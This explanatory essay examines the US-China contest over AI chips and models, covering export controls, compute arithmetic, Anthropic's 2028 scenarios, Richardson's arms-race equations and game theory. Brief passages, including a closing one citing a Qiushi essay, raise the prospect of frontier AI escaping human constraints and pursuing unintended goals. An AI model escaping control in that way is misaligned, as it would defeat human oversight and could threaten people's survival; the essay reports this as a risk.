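# The US-China AI and chip race, and what it takes to keep a technology lead

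## The chip and AI contest and the argument about who will win it

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and the specialised chips it runs on. American companies design the leading chips and have produced most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Chinese companies follow some months behind, with fewer and weaker chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what its firms may sell to China and has pressed its allies to do the same. China was already subsidising its own chip industry and has continued to do so.

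Many American officials, executives and analysts describe this contest as an arms race and believe their side will win it. Their argument starts with allied capacity, meaning what firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other partner countries can design and make together. China relies more on state-backed development, in which the government steers a technology and pays for much of it. They argue that if allied firms keep innovating and Washington keeps their best products out of Chinese hands, the United States will stay ahead through the years in which AI matters most. This argument depends largely on how AI chips work and how few companies can make them.

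### What an AI chip does and how it comes to exist

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Adjusting those numbers, and later using them, consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is flexible but does only a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them in parallel. Such chips supply most of the computing power available to train and run AI models, which is known as compute.

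Training needs so many chips because it takes so much arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 6*ND* operations. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100, working at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them would need 17 days, if they can exchange data fast enough to act as one machine.

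Running a finished model, called inference, takes about 2*N* operations per token. That is far fewer than training takes, but the work recurs with every request, and a model that works on a task for hours produces many tokens. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving customers of its current one. Inference also strains a different part of the hardware than training does, because the chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory. Memory speed therefore often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does.

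No company or country makes such a chip from start to finish. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon in the United States, or at Huawei in China, first lay out tens of billions of transistors in specialised design software. They then send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips, Samsung of South Korea is a distant competitor, and Huawei depends mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. A foundry builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon, which takes months.

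Lithography mainly determines how small the transistors can be. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the foundry then etches the silicon along the pattern. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They can still print small features by exposing the same layer several times with slight offsets, but each extra pass takes time and ruins some chips.

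The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. In the last stage, packaging, a factory joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC also leads in packaging.

At several points along this chain, one to three companies supply almost the whole world, and all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it. American confidence rests on that fact, but Washington is limited in what it can do alone because the key machines are Dutch, the main foundry is Taiwanese and most of the memory is Korean.

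### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

An export control is a rule that forbids people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list controlled items and require licences for them. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each sale. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. Its foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to things that foreigners make with American technology, so it can bind a foundry in Taiwan.

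The present controls date from 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy and to make certain high-end chips with military uses. The first version covered only powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it to China legally.

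A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, which made it illegal to sell the H800 to China. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the package, in force from 17 November 2023, as an effort to close loopholes in the first rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less arithmetic power but fast memory, so it is good for inference but poor for training. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

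The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the parameters of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

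At the end of December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the American frontier on some tasks, and reported a training cost of about $6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which added the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI had introduced a few months before. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Critics of the export controls saw this as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use chips more efficiently because chips were scarce, so the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow.

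Policy on particular chips then went back and forth. According to Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved sales of the far stronger H200 in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the H200 decision in January 2026, with case-by-case review and a list of conditions. By November the direction had changed again. A new rule targeted remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network without owning or importing them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

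### Six premises

People who expect the United States to win seldom write out everything their conclusion depends on. It needs at least six premises.

1. The two countries are in a race that neither will leave. If both would accept limits, or if one of them is pursuing something else, then winning is not the only way to be safe.
2. Compute largely decides who has the best AI. If clever methods or copying can stand in for chips, an advantage in chips buys little.
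3. Allied capacity and innovation will outpace Chinese state-backed development. A lead in 2026 is no guarantee of one in 2030, and China has overtaken established producers in other industries.
4. China can be denied American chips and models. Denial means measures that keep a rival from obtaining or using the leader's technology. It has to cope with smuggling, with remote access and with distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, stronger model.
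5. A lead of a year or two is worth a great deal. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, among others, doubts this, and holds that nations gain more from spreading a technology through their economies than from having it first.
6. Seeking the lead does not create dangers greater than its benefits. A race may tempt companies to skip safety work or frighten governments into rash acts, and even a firm supporter of the race such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since written in favour of pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

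An opponent does not have to deny all of these claims. Someone can accept that America will stay ahead in chips and still think the lead is worth little, or that it is valuable but too dangerous to pursue.

The premises about compute, production and denial meet in one quantity, the compute ratio, which is the leader's total compute divided by the follower's:

*R* = (American compute) / (Chinese-made + imported + remotely accessed compute)

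Allied chip production increases the numerator of the ratio, and Chinese production increases the first term of the denominator. Denial targets the other two terms. If Chinese factories make few chips, the ratio depends heavily on how many chips leak, so an advocate who is very confident about allied production has a stronger reason to worry about enforcement. The formula doesn't capture distillation, which narrows the gap between models without changing either side's chip count, though the follower still needs some compute to do it.

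### Who makes the argument

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, publicly abandoned the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States only had to stay a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

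A sliding scale lets a rival buy better chips as the newest chips improve, so the gap stays roughly constant, whereas under a fixed limit it can grow with each new generation. The H200 decision was a partial return to the sliding scale, since it opened the way to sales of a chip that was strong but no longer the newest.

Sullivan's speech set out four pillars, in this order: investing in research and industry, attracting foreign talent, protecting technology, and building alliances. He pointed out that the $52 billion in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in America, was more than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. But he gave no number or end point. "As large as possible" gives no way to tell when the policy has succeeded, or how much cost to American firms and allies is too much. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that Washington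 needs a clear definition of success, and he criticised the old assumption that China was running the same race a few steps behind. In an interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden approach as "compete like hell" combined with intensive diplomacy to keep competition from turning into conflict.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* describes a much more literal race. Congress created the twelve-member commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The report's first recommendation, published in November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government would sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority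 for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

The commission's proposal sets a finish line, AGI, but defines it unclearly. The same sentence describes AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those two thresholds could be years apart, so a government that had passed one could not be sure it had won. The proposal also relies more than Sullivan's speech does on the idea that arriving first is worth almost any expense.

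DeepSeek's releases prompted the most careful early defence of premise 2, Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei argued that a cheap Chinese model did not weaken the case for controls. He began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. For illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Each tenfold increase then adds 20 percentage points, so a rival with half the compute would be only about 6 points behind, while one with a hundredth of it would be 40 points behind. If returns look anything like this, a modest advantage in compute hardly matters and only a very large one produces a clear lead.

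His second point was that efficiency keeps improving for everyone. An idea that doubles the value of each chip lets a company get the same result for half the money. Amodei estimated that such ideas together improve efficiency perhaps fourfold a year. He calculated that a year of ordinary progress should have made a model as good as the best American ones three to four times cheaper. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, by a factor of about two on the cost curve, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend. He judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. He added that companies spend the same money or more to train a better model rather than keep the savings, so the side with more chips gains from the new ideas too.

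That reply is strong against the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant. It is weaker as proof that chips decide the contest, because it assumes that good ideas reach both sides at about the same speed. If Chinese labs pick up American ideas quickly and American labs are slower to pick up Chinese ones, the United States loses part of the benefit of its advantage in chips.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China obtained millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with two powers holding such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. He admitted that nobody knew whether that would last,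 but he hoped that AI would help build better AI, so that a temporary lead could become a durable one. He also made the rough but useful argument that a $1 billion smuggling trade can be hidden, but one of $10 billion or $100 billion is hard to hide. In a footnote he wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance and that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits.

The Trump administration made this language official in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by saying that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the president's preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, called for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged". The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, mostly through lighter regulation; new data centres, chip factories and power supply; and diplomacy, which covers both tighter export controls and selling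 American chips, models and software abroad. It puts more weight than Sullivan or Amodei had on adoption, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, a government or an army. It identifies slow adoption in large organisations as the main obstacle to using AI fully.

Selling to allies is hard to reconcile with dominating them. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition of the plan annotated by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri observed that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud companies and might read "dominance" as a warning. His colleague Geoff Gertz added that American trade policy had led partners to question whether the United States could be trusted. This is a problem for anyone who counts on allied capacity, because the governments and firms that control the Dutch, Japanese, Korean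 and Taiwanese shares of it can make their own decisions.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued for stricter limits on China's access to chip technology before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He acknowledged that China has engineers, energy and a state able to mobilise both, but argued that compute would probably decide the outcome. By the estimates he cited, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Huawei would produce advanced AI compute equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. Feith told the senators that this advantage was not "self-executing", and much of his testimony lists areas where the Trump administration had allowed it to weaken. He regarded chipmaking equipment as perhaps the most important of these, because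 it would let China keep producing chips for years.

Feith also answered the objection that controls drive China to build its own industry. He argued that Beijing wants self-reliance anyway, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. This is convincing about motives, but it poses a problem for premise 3, because in all these industries Chinese state-backed development caught up with foreign competitors and in several cases beat them. Defending the premise requires showing that advanced chips are a different kind of product from solar panels. Feith's answer is that the controls make the difference by withholding time, tools and know-how.

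### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most developed version of the argument, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. The paper covers all six premises and gives a figure for the lead Anthropic wants. It keeps the core of the 2025 essay by Amodei, who runs the company, but says much more about what China might do with a model that is slightly worse and very widely used.

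Anthropic's paper gives three reasons for wanting democracies to lead. First, authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI could do much of their work, which would make repression more complete and require fewer people. Second, AI will shift the military balance, and Anthropic expects a state to be able to field a new capability in weeks. Third, if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, firms on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic therefore argues, contrary to the usual worry about racing, that a close contest is dangerous and a large lead leaves room for care. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and says they are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead.

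Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or which countries make the best use of AI in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

The paper ranks intelligence first, because capability drives the other fronts, and says little about resilience. It also concedes that intelligence is not enough, since a China with slightly weaker models could come out ahead overall if it put them to use faster at home and sold them cheaply abroad.

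Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, though it called such estimates uncertain. It thought the lead in chips was much larger, citing a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It attributes the smaller gap in models to the talent of Chinese researchers and to two workarounds. Chinese labs get American compute through smuggling and foreign data centres. They also exploit American models, both by harvesting answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, a practice called distillation, and by using the models as tools in their own research. Anthropic argues that blocking both workarounds would widen the gap in models towards the gap in chips.

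In the first scenario, Washington has tightened the controls, punished distillation and promoted American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American lab releases a model with a striking new ability that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to fix security flaws in their software before Chinese hackers have equally good tools, and to write the rules for the technology. The lead then reinforces itself, because countries prefer to join the stronger side, their purchases enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger coalition gives Washington more leverage over Beijing.

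In the paper's second scenario, the loopholes stay open or the controls are loosened. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and a state campaign has spread them through China's economy and armed forces. China can meet demand at home with American chips that its companies buy under licence, smuggle or use remotely, which frees Huawei's older chips for sale abroad. Cheap Chinese data centres then spread through poorer countries, running models that are second-best but good enough. If that is right, American firms could lose customers in third countries as a result of chip sales to China, the opposite of what supporters of such sales expect.

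Both scenarios make the outcome depend on American policy. Two other futures are at least as easy to imagine. In one, Washington tightens all its restrictions and China catches up anyway, through better domestic chips or more efficient methods. In the other, the controls stay leaky and the United States keeps its lead because it builds so much more. Anthropic argues against the first. It sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers can challenge the allied lead, and it holds that more compute also allows more experiments, which lead to more discoveries that save compute. The paper hardly discusses the second, although a reader who believes its figures for Huawei might well ask about it.

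The target of 12 to 24 months has a similar weakness. The company cites a study that gives America roughly 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens access, but it shows no calculation linking that ratio to the target. The ratio is also far below the 43 to 111 that Feith's production figures imply. The two ratios measure different things, since Huawei's output for one year is only part of what Chinese labs can use. They also have older stock, chips from other Chinese makers and whatever they import or rent.

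Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells frontier models, and Chinese labs sell cheaper ones, so fewer chips for those labs, penalties for distillation and government help in exporting American AI would all protect or enlarge its market. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China, so the public argument between the two companies is partly about revenue. Anthropic's interest doesn't refute the paper, but it is a good reason to look for outside evidence on points where the company both supplies the evidence and stands to benefit, especially on how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation.

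In the paper, Anthropic writes that the word "race" suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and that it expects an ongoing contest for advantage instead. Yet the paper also calls the competition "in large part a race for compute", speaks of a lead that policymakers could "lock in", and describes 2026 as the year in which America may break away. If the contest has no end, a country has to keep competing for decades, at a level of effort it can sustain and perhaps under agreed limits, whereas a brief chance to secure a lasting lead calls for moving as fast as possible. Whether either country could ever safely slow down therefore depends in part on which description fits the rivalry better.

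## What makes a competition an arms race

Two countries are in an arms race when each builds up its forces because the other is doing so, and each judges its forces by comparison with the other's. If two neighbours enlarge their armies in the same years, one to fight rebels and the other because it has struck oil, they are not in a race, because neither is reacting to the other. There is also no race if a country needs twenty coastguard ships no matter how many its neighbour buys.

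James Lewis writes in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis that the idea of an arms race became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its rivals were building battleships against each other. In 1909 the British government heard reports that Germany was speeding up its programme and ordered eight battleships instead of the four its thriftier ministers had wanted.

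Some other contests resemble arms races but work differently. In a patent race, companies compete to make one invention, and the race ends when the winner gets the exclusive rights. The losers have wasted their money, but losing doesn't expose them to attack. Firms in an ordinary market also react to each other, but several of them can profit at once if the market grows. States in a race for prestige want to impress an audience and can stop once they have done so. The United States landed men on the Moon in July 1969, and within fifteen months NASA had cancelled three of the remaining landings. A country in an arms race can't safely stop while its rival keeps building.

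### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, turned the idea into two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + m

dy/dt = lx − by + n

*x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, such as their yearly military spending, and dx/dt is how fast the first country's level is rising. The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival, so a large *k* means a nervous or ambitious government. The term −*ax* is the restraining effect of cost, which grows with the size of the forces. The constant *m* covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's present forces, such as an old grievance. For the second country, *l*, *b* and *n* correspond to *k*, *a* and *m*.

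Whether the race settles depends on what happens to one extra unit of arms. The first country stops changing when *ax* = *ky* + *m*, so one more unit of *y* eventually raises *x* by *k/a*. In the same way, one more unit of *x* eventually raises *y* by *l/b*. A unit that goes all the way round therefore comes back as *kl/ab*. If that is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before and the race settles. If it is more than 1, each round adds more. The condition for stability is

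ab > kl

The exact solution gives the same result. Departures from the balance point grow or shrink at the two rates ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)], which are both negative only when *ab* exceeds *kl*. In that case, the first country settles at *x* = (bm + kn)/(ab − kl) and the second at *y* = (an + lm)/(ab − kl).

Take two identical countries that start at 20, with *a* = *b* = 0.4 and *m* = *n* = 10, and change only how strongly they react:

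| Year | Weak reaction (k = l = 0.2) | Strong reaction (k = l = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 39 | 98 |
| 10 | 46 | 226 |
| 20 | 49 | 787 |

With the weak reaction, *ab* is 0.16 and *kl* is 0.04, and both countries level off at 50. With the strong reaction, *kl* is 0.25 and nothing in the model stops them.

Spending nearly doubles in the first five years even in the race that settles, so an observer in year 5 could easily mistake it for a runaway. If *k* and *l* were zero, spending in both countries would still rise from 20 to 25, each for its own reasons. Parallel growth is therefore weak evidence of an arms race. Showing that there is one requires evidence of reaction, meaning that one side did something it would not have done if the other had stood still.

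Richardson fitted his model to European military budgets from 1909 to 1913, and it matched them closely, though he had only a handful of data points. He wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he didn't think governments had to behave that way.

### Why a peaceful country might race

Even a government that thinks carefully may still decide to arm. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that wants only to be safe buys weapons, its neighbour cannot be sure of its motives and buys more, and both end up less secure. Jervis thought that how severe this dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where defence is easier and looks different from attack,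 a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening others. The dilemma is most severe where attack is easier and preparations for attack and defence look alike.

Peaceful and hostile uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A data centre that trains a model for drug research can also train one for cyberattacks, and outsiders can't see which it is doing. It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence, because a model that finds flaws in software helps whichever side uses it first.

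Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that it is rational for a state that wants only security to race if falling behind would expose it to attack or coercion and restraint would not calm its rival, for instance because the rival is driven by greed rather than fear. He considers racing a mistake if the state can already defend itself, or if its build-up would make a frightened rival more dangerous. In his view, some arms races are a reasonable response to a dangerous world, while others come from bad information or from domestic groups that profit from them.

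Game theory represents the choice as a small table. In the two tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff, ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
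|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. The tables differ only in whether a country would rather win alone or have both countries hold back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gains one point by racing whatever China does, so racing is the better move even if it trusts China completely. In the stag hunt, the better move depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that China will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections and talks can therefore change the outcome by raising *p*.

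An AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if the winner gains safe and lasting dominance, but a stag hunt if a hurried superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might escape everyone's control. Game theory can't settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about AI.

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when the game repeats. A country that breaks a bargain gains 1 point now but, if the other side then races permanently, loses 1 point in every later round. Keeping the bargain is worthwhile if the country values each round at least half as much as the one before it. But this works only if cheating is visible and there are later rounds. If one breakthrough could settle the contest, there may be no later rounds, so believing in such a breakthrough makes restraint much harder to sustain.

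In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years of experience in China, argues that Washington has misjudged which game it is playing. He thinks the military contest is closest to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the commercial one to a repeated stag hunt, in which no hunter can catch the stag alone. He describes the United States as chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work in factories, hospitals and schools. Separating the two contests is sensible, but the comparison to a lone hunter assumes, without proving it, that the United States cannot build superintelligence alone. If American companies can do so, as several of their leaders expect, the comparison does not fit.

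### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a hard case for any definition of an arms race, because one side was reacting to forces that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Intelligence estimates over the next year allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of secret spy flights that he could not discuss in public, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

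By September 1961, American analysts had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four. Although the United States was ahead, it kept building and had 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union began a large build-up in the 1960s, partly in response, and overtook the United States around 1970.

Richardson's model can be adjusted to include a false estimate. If the first country reacts to *y* + *e*, where *e* is its error, the extra term *ke* has the same effect as a larger grievance. In the stable example above, a lasting overestimate of 30 raises the first country's level from 50 to 70 and the second's from 50 to 60. Because the rival does build more, the original alarm looks partly justified. Both sides would gradually return to 50 once the first country corrected its estimate. The Americans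 corrected theirs but did not scale back. By then, the air force, the contractors and their supporters in Congress all had a stake in the programme.

A country can race against a rival that is not racing, and its efforts can then start the race it feared. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government which wrongly believed it was in a close AI race might take catastrophic risks, and that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. In November 2017, for example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. In May 2026 Anthropic still estimated that American models were several months ahead.

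Governments also underestimate their rivals. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The missile gap is a reason to check estimates of a rival's progress, but it doesn't justify assuming that the rival is idle.

### Evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other

American officials speak as if they were in a race. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Politicians in both parties use this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who both said at the same hearing that America must beat China.

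Chinese officials have set themselves a similar goal in more general terms. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. At a study session of the Party leadership in October 2018, Xi Jinping called on China to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) describes an escalating competition over models in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance") and says that Chinese developers are closing the gap with American ones. But politicians call many things races, and an ambition to lead could come entirely from Richardson's *m*.

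Military programmes fit the definition better, because each military cites the other as a reason to hurry and what matters for a military is its strength relative to its rivals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems, arguing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully share human goals. The Pentagon's request for AI spending had already risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as the coming form of war and criticised the American build-up.

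The clearest reactions are in trade. On 2 December 2024 Washington extended its chip controls, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. At the end of September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, which are used in high-performance magnets. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this pattern a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures push a cornered China to look for leverage.

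In these exchanges, each government responded to the other within days, but it did so by withholding metals or chips, which added nothing to its own AI or weapons. The exchanges also stopped after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and both governments suspended their latest measures for a year. That looks more like hard bargaining, in which each side hurts the other to get a concession, than like a spiral. American controls contribute to a build-up indirectly, by giving Beijing another reason to fund its own chip industry.

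### Evidence that the word fits badly

Lewis, writing for CEPA, points out that AI as a whole is not a weapon, that dozens of private firms build it for profit, and that nobody can count it as navies once counted battleships. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for the whole competition because AI has uses throughout the economy, but accept that the competition may include an arms race in military AI. Some prefer the term "technology race", meaning a competition that combines the fear in an arms race with the reward for finishing first in a patent race.

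Because AI is broadly useful, the second half of the definition fits it less well. If a Chinese hospital gets a better diagnostic model, Americans lose nothing, and may gain if its developer publishes the model. But that half of the definition still partly applies, because the armed forces use the same chips and often the same models.

American policy on chips is also hard to square with an arms race. The Trump administration approved sales of the H20 and then the stronger H200 to China, whereas no one sold battleships to Germany in 1909. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. It may instead have been in a different kind of race. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American chips and software, and by that definition a sale to China counts as progress. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the change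 in policy as a move from guarding the American advantage in chips to exploiting it through exports. Graylin distinguishes four kinds of contest: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race of secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race, in which the side with the most users does best and several can prosper. The contest Sacks describes would be a platform race. By November 2026, Washington had returned to denial with its new rule on remote access, so it has not settled on one kind of contest.

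### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans do not support the assumption, behind much of the American argument, that Beijing is hurrying towards AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would need.

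Beijing has limited what its own companies can buy. According to Graylin, after Washington allowed sales of H200 chips, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Remarks by the US commerce secretary in the spring of 2026 suggested that no sales had gone through. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and believed that chips would decide who got it, would be unlikely to reject the best chips available. Beijing might restrict purchases if it was planning for a longer contest and wanted Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

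All this could mean that Chinese leaders don't want a sprint, or that they want one and lack the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs with fewer chips and less money. In Richardson's terms, a high cost *a* and a weak reaction *k* both keep spending down, so an outsider who sees only the spending can't tell which is responsible. The difference matters because, if cost is holding China back, it would speed up as soon as it had more chips.

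China's company leaders are more openly ambitious than its government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, "a very plain idea". The writer had the impression that Chinese firms now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

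China's official language on the dangers of AI has shifted quickly. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a legendary fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily, according to *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on his speech by the state news agency Xinhua. In September, after American researchers had warned of human extinction, China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Then on 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a similar warning. Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival.

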